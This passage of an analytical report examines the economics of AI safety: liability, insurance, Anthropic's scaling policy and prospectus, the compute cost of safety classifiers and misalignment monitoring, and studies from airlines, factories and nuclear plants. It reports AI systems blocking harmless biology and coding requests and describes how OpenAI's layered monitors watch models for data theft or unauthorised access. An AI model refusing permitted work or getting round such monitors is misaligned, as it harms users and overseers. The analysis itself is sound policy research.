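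This shortfall doesn't always make the final product less safe. As long as the agencies make up the difference, the total stays at k_m, and the main loss is that five agencies pay separately for work the provider could have done once. The product is less safe when the best level of provider investment would exceed what the agencies want on their own, which is more likely when there are many agencies. Even then, the provider may invest at least as much as would maximise industry profit, because agencies will also pay for an advantage over one another.

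Tsoy then compares several ways for a government to intervene:

| Intervention | Effect on safety work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the agencies' finished systems | Rises if the minimum is above what agencies would choose anyway | Agencies may stop using the model |
| Minimum safety work by the provider | The provider does more and the agencies may do less, but the total never falls | The provider may leave the market |
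| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Profits fall, which may slow adoption |
| Subsidies | Rises if the money goes to the agencies when they add their own training, and otherwise to the provider | The government needs to find the money |

Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability for the provider increases safety work if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the new liability mainly makes the business less profitable, which can reduce safety work.

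Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk, so these results apply only to everyday errors. In the model, providers also don't race to release first, and extra safety training never makes the product less useful. When Tsoy extends the model to several providers, competition lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment. The race models reach a different result largely because safety work in them reduces a lab's speed or performance. Tsoy's results are therefore a good reason to expect travel agencies to get reliable chatbots, but they are weak evidence about whether labs will test enough for dangers to the public.

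### Making companies pay for harm

Liability law can give companies a reason to prevent some harms that customers ignore. Suppose extra testing would cost a lab $1 billion and cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 4% to 1%. This would reduce expected harm by $1.5 billion, so a lab that would have to pay for the accident will do the testing.

Now suppose the accident would cost $1 trillion, and the testing cuts its chance from 0.2% to 0.05%. Expected harm again falls by $1.5 billion. But a lab worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so the testing reduces its own expected losses by only $150 million, and it skips the testing. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and liability does less to prevent disasters that are larger and rarer.

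Victims also have to show who caused the harm. A criminal might use models from several labs to plan a cyberattack, or an open model that anyone can download and run unmonitored. If courts identify the responsible lab in only one case out of four, labs can expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm. In principle, courts could correct this by quadrupling the damages when they do identify the lab. But a lab worth $100 billion could pay quadrupled damages in full only if the harm was $25 billion or less.

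Some harms are unlikely to reach a court. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) describes a register of 103 AI risks that includes the case of a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying too much on an algorithm. The doctor's future patients would probably have no one to sue.

Insurance can make a company pay for a distant risk every year, through its premiums. If an insurer charges less for a well-tested model, testing saves the lab money right away. But the insurer has to estimate the risk and check the lab's precautions, and it has no past claims to work from for disasters that have never happened. A lab also has little financial reason to insure against damage greater than the value of its assets, because the extra cover would protect victims rather than shareholders.

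A government could make such insurance compulsory, but only if insurers can sell it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Liability may also discourage labs from being open. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A lab that expects this may investigate or publish less, and then outsiders will know less about the risks.

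### Can one careful company raise its rivals' standards?

A lab that profits from a reputation for safety might lead others to copy it. Rivals may not want to look careless by comparison, and the lab's published methods make imitation cheaper. Courts and regulators can also use its practices as a benchmark for responsible conduct.

Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). An unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists a "race to the top" among the ways the company expected the policy to work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, according to Blockchain News, and other companies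 have since followed.

The timing makes some influence plausible. But governments were pressing labs for such policies in the same period, so rivals might have written them anyway. A framework is also visible to outsiders and costs little to publish, so its existence doesn't show that Anthropic raised its rivals' standards. Showing that would require comparing the rivals' testing time or safety staff before and after.

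One company's example can also lead others to do less on safety. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. GovAI thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company wouldn't follow, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

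Another post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This condition protects a careful company from falling behind. It also gives rivals less reason to raise their standards, because a rival that wants Anthropic to relax its standards only has to keep its own low.

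Legislation could remove that option. Lansing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, after opposing an earlier, stronger bill. A law that requires every lab to do what a careful one already does would end the careful lab's cost disadvantage. Lansing suspects that Anthropic also wants to keep control over the content of the rules. Anthropic could have both motives, and the public would still benefit if the rules were strict enough.

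### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public in November. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's commitment to safety as part of what investors are buying. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to experts interviewed for Ortutay's *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (2026), the company still has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society.

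The State of AI argues that Anthropic's earlier warnings about AI did it little harm because they set it apart from competitors, whereas misleading statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences. That legal risk makes the prospectus better evidence than marketing. But companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, and these warnings rarely include a probability or a sum of money.

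According to a passage Lansing quotes from the risk section, any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage the business. A company known for safety probably has more to lose from such a controversy than its rivals do. The wording also suggests that the company has a motive to prevent embarrassment as well as harm, and the two can require different spending.

Anthropic also lists being careful among its risks. Regulators might use its disclosures to impose stricter requirements on it than on less transparent competitors, and the rules it supports could slow its growth. The company also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, Nolan reports.

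Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety, to make it sound more like a normal company. If that reading is correct, Anthropic doubted that investors would reward such spending. Chakravorti objects that the document covers harms only as costs to Anthropic. For example, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions loss of skills. That focus is unsurprising in a document written for investors, but it indicates which harms the company expects to affect its profits.

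Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors can react within minutes if the company delays a model for more testing, though they will never see any accident the testing prevents. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that shareholders would have reasons to pressure the company if its safety decisions hurt profits. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. The company's employees, who would have to carry out that promise, hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion.

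## How much safety measures add to the cost of a model

The race models include the assumption that safety work slows a lab down or makes its product worse, but not an estimate of how much. Some figures for this alignment tax exist, covering extra compute, lost performance, refusals of harmless requests, and delay. Anthropic and OpenAI produced most of them by testing their own systems. The tests used different baselines, so the percentages can't be added together.

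### Extra compute

The best-documented safeguard is a set of classifiers that Anthropic uses to screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model, even though Anthropic had built the classifiers from a smaller model to save compute. That version cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

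A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that these costs had made the first version less practical to deploy. They tried three replacements. The first was a classifier that read each answer together with the question, which caught more attacks but cost 50% more. The second used a small classifier to read everything and pass suspicious conversations to a larger one. The third replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes as it writes.

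| System | Running cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings come mostly from not running the expensive classifier. If the first stage costs c₁ per conversation, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction f, the average cost is

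c₁ + f × c₂

In the two-stage system, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%, so the average cost was roughly 0.43 × c₂. The probe costs almost nothing to run. The researchers calculate that, for one open model, it needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe also passed only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which lowers the average cost to about 0.055 × c₂, an eightfold reduction that matches what they measured. Newer underlying models and better software also cut the cost of the larger classifier by about two thirds.

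The cost figures are more reliable than the comparison of weaknesses. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system, one in the final system, two in the second and five in the third. The last three counts are so small that chance could easily have changed their order.

If the older system added 23.7%, a system that costs 3.5% as much would add about 0.8%. This fits Anthropic's statement that the new version adds roughly 1% if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4, one of its larger models. The percentage would probably be higher for a small model, because a classifier of a given size costs about the same to run whichever model it is used with.

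Amodei gives a figure between these two in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the total cost of serving some of Anthropic's models, and that they reduce its margins. He doesn't name the models, and the figure may be for classifiers that predate the cheapest design. His percentage is also a share of the total cost, including the classifiers. Measured that way, the 2025 system's 23.7% would be about 19%.

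OpenAI's monitoring is much more expensive relative to the work it covers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI estimated the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than adjusting it in training, though some training also requires a lot of inference because the model has to attempt tasks before it can learn from them.

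The new monitoring covers evaluations and trial-and-error training that involve tools and models at least as capable as one called Sol. For a stronger model, Astra, it covers all inference with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions for signs of problems such as data theft or unauthorised access. The investigators use more compute as a case becomes more serious. By late October the system had four automated layers before human responders (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

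That is harder than checking a chat for one dangerous subject, so the gap between 20% and 1% doesn't show that OpenAI's engineers are less efficient. OpenAI also cautioned that the overhead varies substantially between workloads, and it didn't say in its August post how much of its total compute it monitors, so the 20% can't be read as a share of that total.

*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so its research has to absorb the cost. With a fixed number of chips, each 100 units of compute now covers about 83 units of monitored work and 17 of monitoring, while a rival that skips the monitoring can use all 100 for the work.

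### Performance lost in training

Early evidence of an alignment tax came from training models to follow instructions. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this training made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in some of the model's original training on ordinary text greatly reduced the losses. The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that similar training lowered small models' scores on many tests, but that larger models did as well as before or better. Better methods and larger models seemed able to remove the tax.

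It came back with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" on such a model as a before-and-after comparison:

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning performance before safety training, and J(θ) is its performance afterwards. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems before the training and 72% after, Δ is −8 points and the tax is 8 points. If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax.

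Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning, and one likely cause is the training material. Developers often train reasoning models on safety examples written by people or by another model, which differ from the way the model itself reasons. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested rewriting such examples to resemble the model's own output before training. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary training on one dataset and 21.2% higher on another, and the model's safety was maintained. The further the examples were from the model's own style, the more its reasoning declined.

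This suggests that a good part of the loss in reasoning ability came from poor training methods rather than from safety itself. But the two percentages compare the new method only with ordinary safety training, so they don't show that the models reasoned as well as they had before any safety training.

The losses can be much larger outside language models. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner, who trained image classifiers on four sets of faces and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. Adding noise in training to protect people's privacy lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points and reduced fairness. Training on more varied images to make the classifiers robust had the fewest side effects and improved accuracy. No method improved all four properties.

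In another study that Stanford HAI covers, Wasif and colleagues looked at institutions that train a shared model without pooling their data. Stronger privacy protection cut accuracy at detecting Alzheimer's disease by 14.8 percentage points. Encryption affected institutions more evenly, but needed two to three times as much computing power.

A third study, by Cecchini and colleagues, is weaker evidence of a trade-off. They compared 11 language models and found that none ranked first on all three of robustness, accuracy and avoiding toxic text. But the models came from different developers and differed in many ways, so we can't tell from the scores whether improving one property made another worse. Stanford HAI cautions that all this research concerns specific tasks and not general-purpose AI. The research supports the idea that such trade-offs are common, but provides little evidence of their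 size in a frontier model.

### Harmless requests refused

A classifier that sometimes blocks harmless requests makes the product worse even if the model behind it is unchanged. Anthropic tested the 2025 classifiers on 5,000 real conversations and found that the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with them than without. That is about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic acknowledged that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

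For the 2026 version, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and called this an 87% drop. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older type of system refused 0.073% of real requests, which would make the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one, so some of the saving in compute may have come with slightly more refusals.

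Averages this low can hide large effects on a few users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). This made the model close to useless for biologists, though someone using it to write software might hardly have noticed. An update in August cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

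In June, the independent testing company Vals AI got a rough measure of the effect by scoring Fable 5 in two ways, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. One score let an older Claude model answer the questions that Fable's classifiers blocked, and the other counted every blocked question as a failure.

| Test | Older model answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
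|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a broad set of tasks | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on the broad index by almost nothing. On science questions they lowered it a great deal, unless the customer had the older model as a backup, in which case the drop was fairly small. The true loss of performance is unknown because the public could never use Fable 5 with its classifiers switched off, and neither column shows what that version would have scored. Anthropic has also changed the classifiers since.

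Safeguards can also become more disruptive to users over time. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new cybersecurity classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Coding matters far more to Anthropic's business than virology does, so even a small increase in harmless coding requests being flagged could be expensive.

### Delay and staff time

Labs rarely publish figures for how long safety measures delay a release. Anthropic came closest with Fable 5's biology safeguards. It wrote that waiting until the classifiers could tell harmless questions from dangerous ones would have held back the whole model by "weeks or months". Instead, it released the model with crude classifiers and refined them afterwards. This avoided one form of the alignment tax, a later release, but created another, the blocking of harmless questions, which mostly affected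 biologists. A lab that measures only release delays would therefore underestimate the burden of its safeguards.

OpenAI wrote that tighter security for its research had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. It paused some training for two weeks and stopped many experiments until engineers could move them to better-isolated computers. A significant number were still waiting in mid-August. The company moved safety and alignment experiments first, because stricter security delays safety research too.

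Building safeguards also takes staff away from other work. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Estimates of running costs don't include that staff time or the roughly 1,700 hours that testers spent attacking the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The testing equals only about a year's work for one person, and a lab can spread its cost over billions of requests. One-off costs like these are a bigger burden for a small lab than for a large one.

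### From percentages to dollars

To turn an overhead into money, multiply it by the compute bill and by the share of that bill it applies to:

added cost = compute bill × share covered × overhead

Epoch AI, a research group, used press reports of company projections to estimate that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025, with revenue of $4.5 billion. Consider an imaginary lab with the same figures and no safeguards, which then applies classifiers to all its traffic without raising prices:

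| Classifiers | Added cost per year | Share of revenue left after inference costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 40% |
| 1% extra | $27 million | 39% |
| 5% of the new total (5.3% extra) | $142 million | 37% |
| 23.7% extra | $640 million | 26% |

Monitoring comes out of a different budget. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training compute at $4.1 billion. Monitoring with a 20% overhead would add $205 million, or 5%, to a bill that size if it applied to a quarter of it, and $820 million if it applied to all of it.

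Suppose the cheapest classifiers cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points. They would prevent $100 million of expected harm and cost $27 million, so society would gain. If the lab would bear 40% of the harm, which is a generous assumption, its own benefit would be $40 million, and it would still have reason to install them.

But if a rival sells a model that is just as good and blocks fewer harmless requests, some customers will switch. If they account for 2% of revenue, the lab loses $90 million in sales and $36 million in profit. The classifiers now cost it $63 million for a benefit of $40 million, so it leaves them out. Most of that $36 million is a transfer to the rival, as with the prize in a race. If there were no close rival, the same customers would complain but stay.

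Leading models often score so close together that safeguards can affect how they compare. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.8% on the tasks it completed itself, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8%. When the testers included tasks that Fable's safeguards had passed to an older model, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%, which doubled the gap from one point to two. A buyer who looks only at the overall ranking wouldn't see how much of the gap came from safeguards.

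Delaying a release can cost a lab as much as compute does. If a new model would raise the imaginary lab's revenue by 10%, each week of delay costs it about $3.5 million in profit at the 40% margin. An eight-week delay costs about as much as running the cheapest classifiers for a year, not counting any customers who sign with a rival.

### Do falling costs weaken the case?

The published overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to around 1% in about a year, and the newer version resisted attacks at least as well. This is good evidence that an expensive safeguard need not stay expensive. Commercial pressure can help, because a lab that pays for its own chips has a strong reason to make safeguards cheaper. Anthropic also published the method, which made it easier for rivals to do the same. Running costs therefore hardly justify a large lab's decision to go without such classifiers.

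The example may not be typical, though. Labs are more likely to write about a safeguard that became cheap than about one they abandoned because it was too expensive. Screening for a few kinds of weapon is also a fairly well-defined task, with clear examples to train on. Nobody can say how much it would cost to make sure that a very capable model has no harmful aims, because researchers don't yet know how to do it.

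The total cost of safety measures can rise even as each measure gets cheaper. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 screened for cybersecurity and AI engineering as well as biology and chemistry, and OpenAI's 20% was for monitoring that had previously covered much less of its work. If labs run more agents on longer tasks, they will have more to check. As prices fall, labs could spend the savings on more safety measures or keep them.

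Labs may still not use a safeguard that costs little. Amodei points out that some AI companies had no such classifiers, and that nothing obliges the others to keep theirs. He fears a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove them to save money. The imaginary lab would now save $27 million a year by removing them, down from $640 million, so it has much less reason to do so. But it would still gain financially if the attacks they prevent would mostly hurt other people and it expected to lose less than $27 million a year without them.

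## What experiments and other industries show about competition and safety

Nobody seems to have measured whether competition changes what AI companies spend on safety, even since the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Gan and Tsoy, both writing in late 2026, built mathematical models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, collected new data, but from members of the public who played the part of companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited evidence on whether the voluntary safety measures adopted by several leading developers work in the long term.

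A direct study of how competition affects AI safety spending would need several labs' safety budgets over several years, plus an event that increased competition for only some of them. There are only a handful of labs, and they disclose little. The best available evidence therefore comes from experiments in which people play games for money, and from industries with longer records. Firms in those industries faced different pressures, such as a shortage of cash, an earnings target or a rival who might finish first, and only some of these resemble the pressures on a frontier lab.

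### A race game for a few pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and told them they represented companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

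Unsafe also paid more in every round. Two players who both chose Safe got 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The drawback was a possible setback at the end, which wiped out a player's earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied faced it, with this probability:

risk of setback = maximum risk × (Unsafe choices / rounds played)

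The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 adults, and 340 finished. Participants received a fixed £2 and could earn up to £5 more, at a rate of £2 per hundred points. The table covers the 338 people in the main analysis and leaves out the opening round.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
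| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 43% |

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but this did not happen. A separate test of participants' appetite for gambling also did not predict who would choose Unsafe. People did choose Unsafe more often at 10%, but the researchers added that group later and, as the table shows, it had a very different mix of nationalities. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

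The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Even the smallest lead wins all of it, so choosing Unsafe once can be worthwhile even if choosing it every round would be foolish. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe gets 59 points, including half the prize. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step and gets 110.4 points, with a 10% chance of losing them all, for an expected score of about 99.

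Participants responded most clearly to their rivals' choices. Among those who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their registered predictions had failed. In another version of the analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

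The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After both players chose Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

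The experiment also can't show that competition makes people take more risks, because every participant had a rival. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, come closer to testing this. In these experiments, participants often took more risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they had little chance of winning, although the results varied with the rules, the participants' gender and how they had done in earlier contests.

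Someone playing for £2 may gamble more casually than a company would, because the company's survival is at stake and its directors and lawyers can object. On the other hand, a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a lab can impose much of its risk on outsiders. The share of Unsafe choices is therefore almost no guide to how often a lab would cut corners on safety. The players' tendency to copy a rival is more likely to hold for labs, because people also often copy each other's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

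### When money is short

Airlines offer some of the longest safety records of any industry. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US carriers from 1957 to 1986 to see whether they had more accidents after less profitable years. An accident meant a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Rose's main estimate was

expected accidents = departures × e^(−0.969 × margin + other factors)

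The margin is the previous year's operating profit as a fraction of sales. The other factors include flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and the year. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, an airline had about 7% fewer accidents. For a typical carrier in the 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

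The estimate is imprecise. If profits made no difference, chance would still produce one at least this far from zero about 7% of the time. But the relationship was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the relationship exists only because some airlines had managers who were better at both profits and safety.

The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller carriers. For them, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2% to 3% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. There were too few accidents to be sure that the groups differed, so Rose also looked at less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, where the difference was clear. An extra point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small carriers and slightly more at large ones.

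Rose's study is about thin profits, which competition can cause, so it is only indirect evidence about competition. Rose found no increase in accident risk after the United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked for the same effect across many industries. They matched government injury records from 25,380 US workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Debt in later years didn't predict injuries, which suggests the injuries weren't causing the debt.

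A growing firm might still borrow heavily and hire inexperienced workers at the same time, so Cohn and Wardlaw examined three events that changed how much cash firms had, for reasons that had little to do with safety. In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis hit firms whose debts happened to be due. Changes in the price of oil gave oil producers more or less cash to spend on their other businesses, though that test covered only 19 firms. The three tests imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Some hidden difference between the firms could explain one of these results, but it is much harder to think of one that would explain all three.

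One explanation for why firms under financial pressure cut safety spending is that its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. An example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators attributed it partly to a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that pressure from lenders on firms that had broken the terms of their loans also made workplaces less safe.

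Cohn and Wardlaw had to study injuries because companies generally don't track how much they spend on safety. AI is therefore not the only industry short of data on safety spending.

### When managers are close to a target

Even a firm with plenty of money can cut back on safety to meet a profit forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared US firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample was 868 firms and excluded financial firms and regulated industries, according to the researchers' summary, reproduced in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider, a workplace-safety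 publication. After the researchers controlled for other factors, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a firm met or just beat its forecast.

A lack of money doesn't explain this well, because the firms that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries. A manager who is slightly short of a target can still reach it by pushing staff harder or postponing maintenance, while one who is far short has less to gain from doing so. Caskey and Ozel found signs of both tactics in heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. The association was weaker where unions had a larger presence and where a firm's insurance premiums depended more on its injury claims.

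A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 also links safety to profitability targets. In BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, the researcher, Madsen, says airlines are safest when they are doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from a profitability goal went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident.

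This partly conflicts with Rose's results, which suggest that airlines doing very badly financially would have the most accidents. But the two studies cover mostly different years and different ranges of airlines, and Madsen measured profits against a goal, so both effects could be real.

Pressure from investors doesn't always make firms less safe. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially firms with weak internal governance. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts were present. Analysts may therefore improve safety by watching a company, even though managers may be tempted to cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts.

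### When nuclear plants entered the market

Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and could keep any savings, so some policymakers feared they would cut spending on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold with how it changed at the rest over the same period. For example, if unplanned shutdowns fell by three a year at the first group and by two at the second, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of one a year. Hausman looked at fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned changes in power that indicated a malfunction. On these measures, the sold reactors became safer, if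 anything, even though they also produced more electricity.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined the effect of the sales on unplanned emergency shutdowns. After they corrected several problems with the data and methods, the improvement was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. This weakens the claim that the sales made reactors safer, but it doesn't suggest that they made reactors more dangerous.

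Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor loses its owner a lot of money. A finished reactor costs far less to run than a fossil-fuel plant, so every day of operation was very profitable, and a safety problem could lead to a long shutdown. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman warned that this incentive depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. Because their liability is limited, owners also have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and the data can't directly measure the risk of one.

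### When someone else might finish first

The best evidence on racing comes from biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which rates the quality of each structure on objective measures. Extra work can improve a structure, but a scientist who takes longer risks being beaten to publication.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that the protein structures with the most scientific potential attracted the most competition, and that scientists completed them faster but to a lower standard. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures produced since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total.

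Hill and Stein tested whether quality was lower only because important proteins are harder to study. They looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a protein's potential and poor-quality work was weaker, which suggests that racing caused at least part of the problem.

The scientists rushed even though losing wasn't a disaster. A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), compared winners and losers of such races. The winners received more attention, but the losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Askell and colleagues' point that latecomers can do well in AI is therefore only partly reassuring, because people can hurry even when a race isn't winner-take-all.

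### Which of these pressures do frontier labs face?

Frontier labs most resemble the racing biologists because they also choose how long to keep improving something before releasing it, while rivals work on something similar. If the same pattern holds, labs will rush their most promising models the most, and those may also be the most dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because a poor protein structure is a problem of quality rather than safety, and later researchers can usually correct it.

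Earnings targets are becoming more relevant. Google DeepMind's parent company has long faced analysts' forecasts, and Anthropic has faced them since its listing. A promised release date could have a similar effect, because a team that is a week behind can still meet it by shortening its testing. None of the studies tests whether release dates have this effect.

How well the evidence on financial strain applies to AI labs is less clear. The largest labs can raise billions of dollars, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the owners and managers of AI startups probably worry about survival as well as market dominance, despite their companies' high valuations. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute alone was well above its revenue. A company in that position relies on investors and could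 come under strain quickly if they lost confidence. Google DeepMind is less exposed because it has a profitable parent. Even in a rich lab, chips can be scarce, and safety researchers have to compete for them with colleagues whose work brings in revenue sooner.

The nuclear evidence is relevant to everyday AI failures, which drive away a lab's customers just as outages cost a reactor's owner money. It is much less reassuring about a rare disaster that would mostly harm people outside the company, and Hausman makes a similar point about reactors.

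### Regulators, victims and accident records

Airlines, factories and nuclear plants had established safety regulators during the periods these studies cover. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration may have constrained the largest airlines more tightly, which could explain why their profits had no clear effect on their safety. Similarly, Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though reaching the market early is valuable, because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of a failure. Outside checks on frontier labs are much newer. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan analyses, dates only from September 2026.

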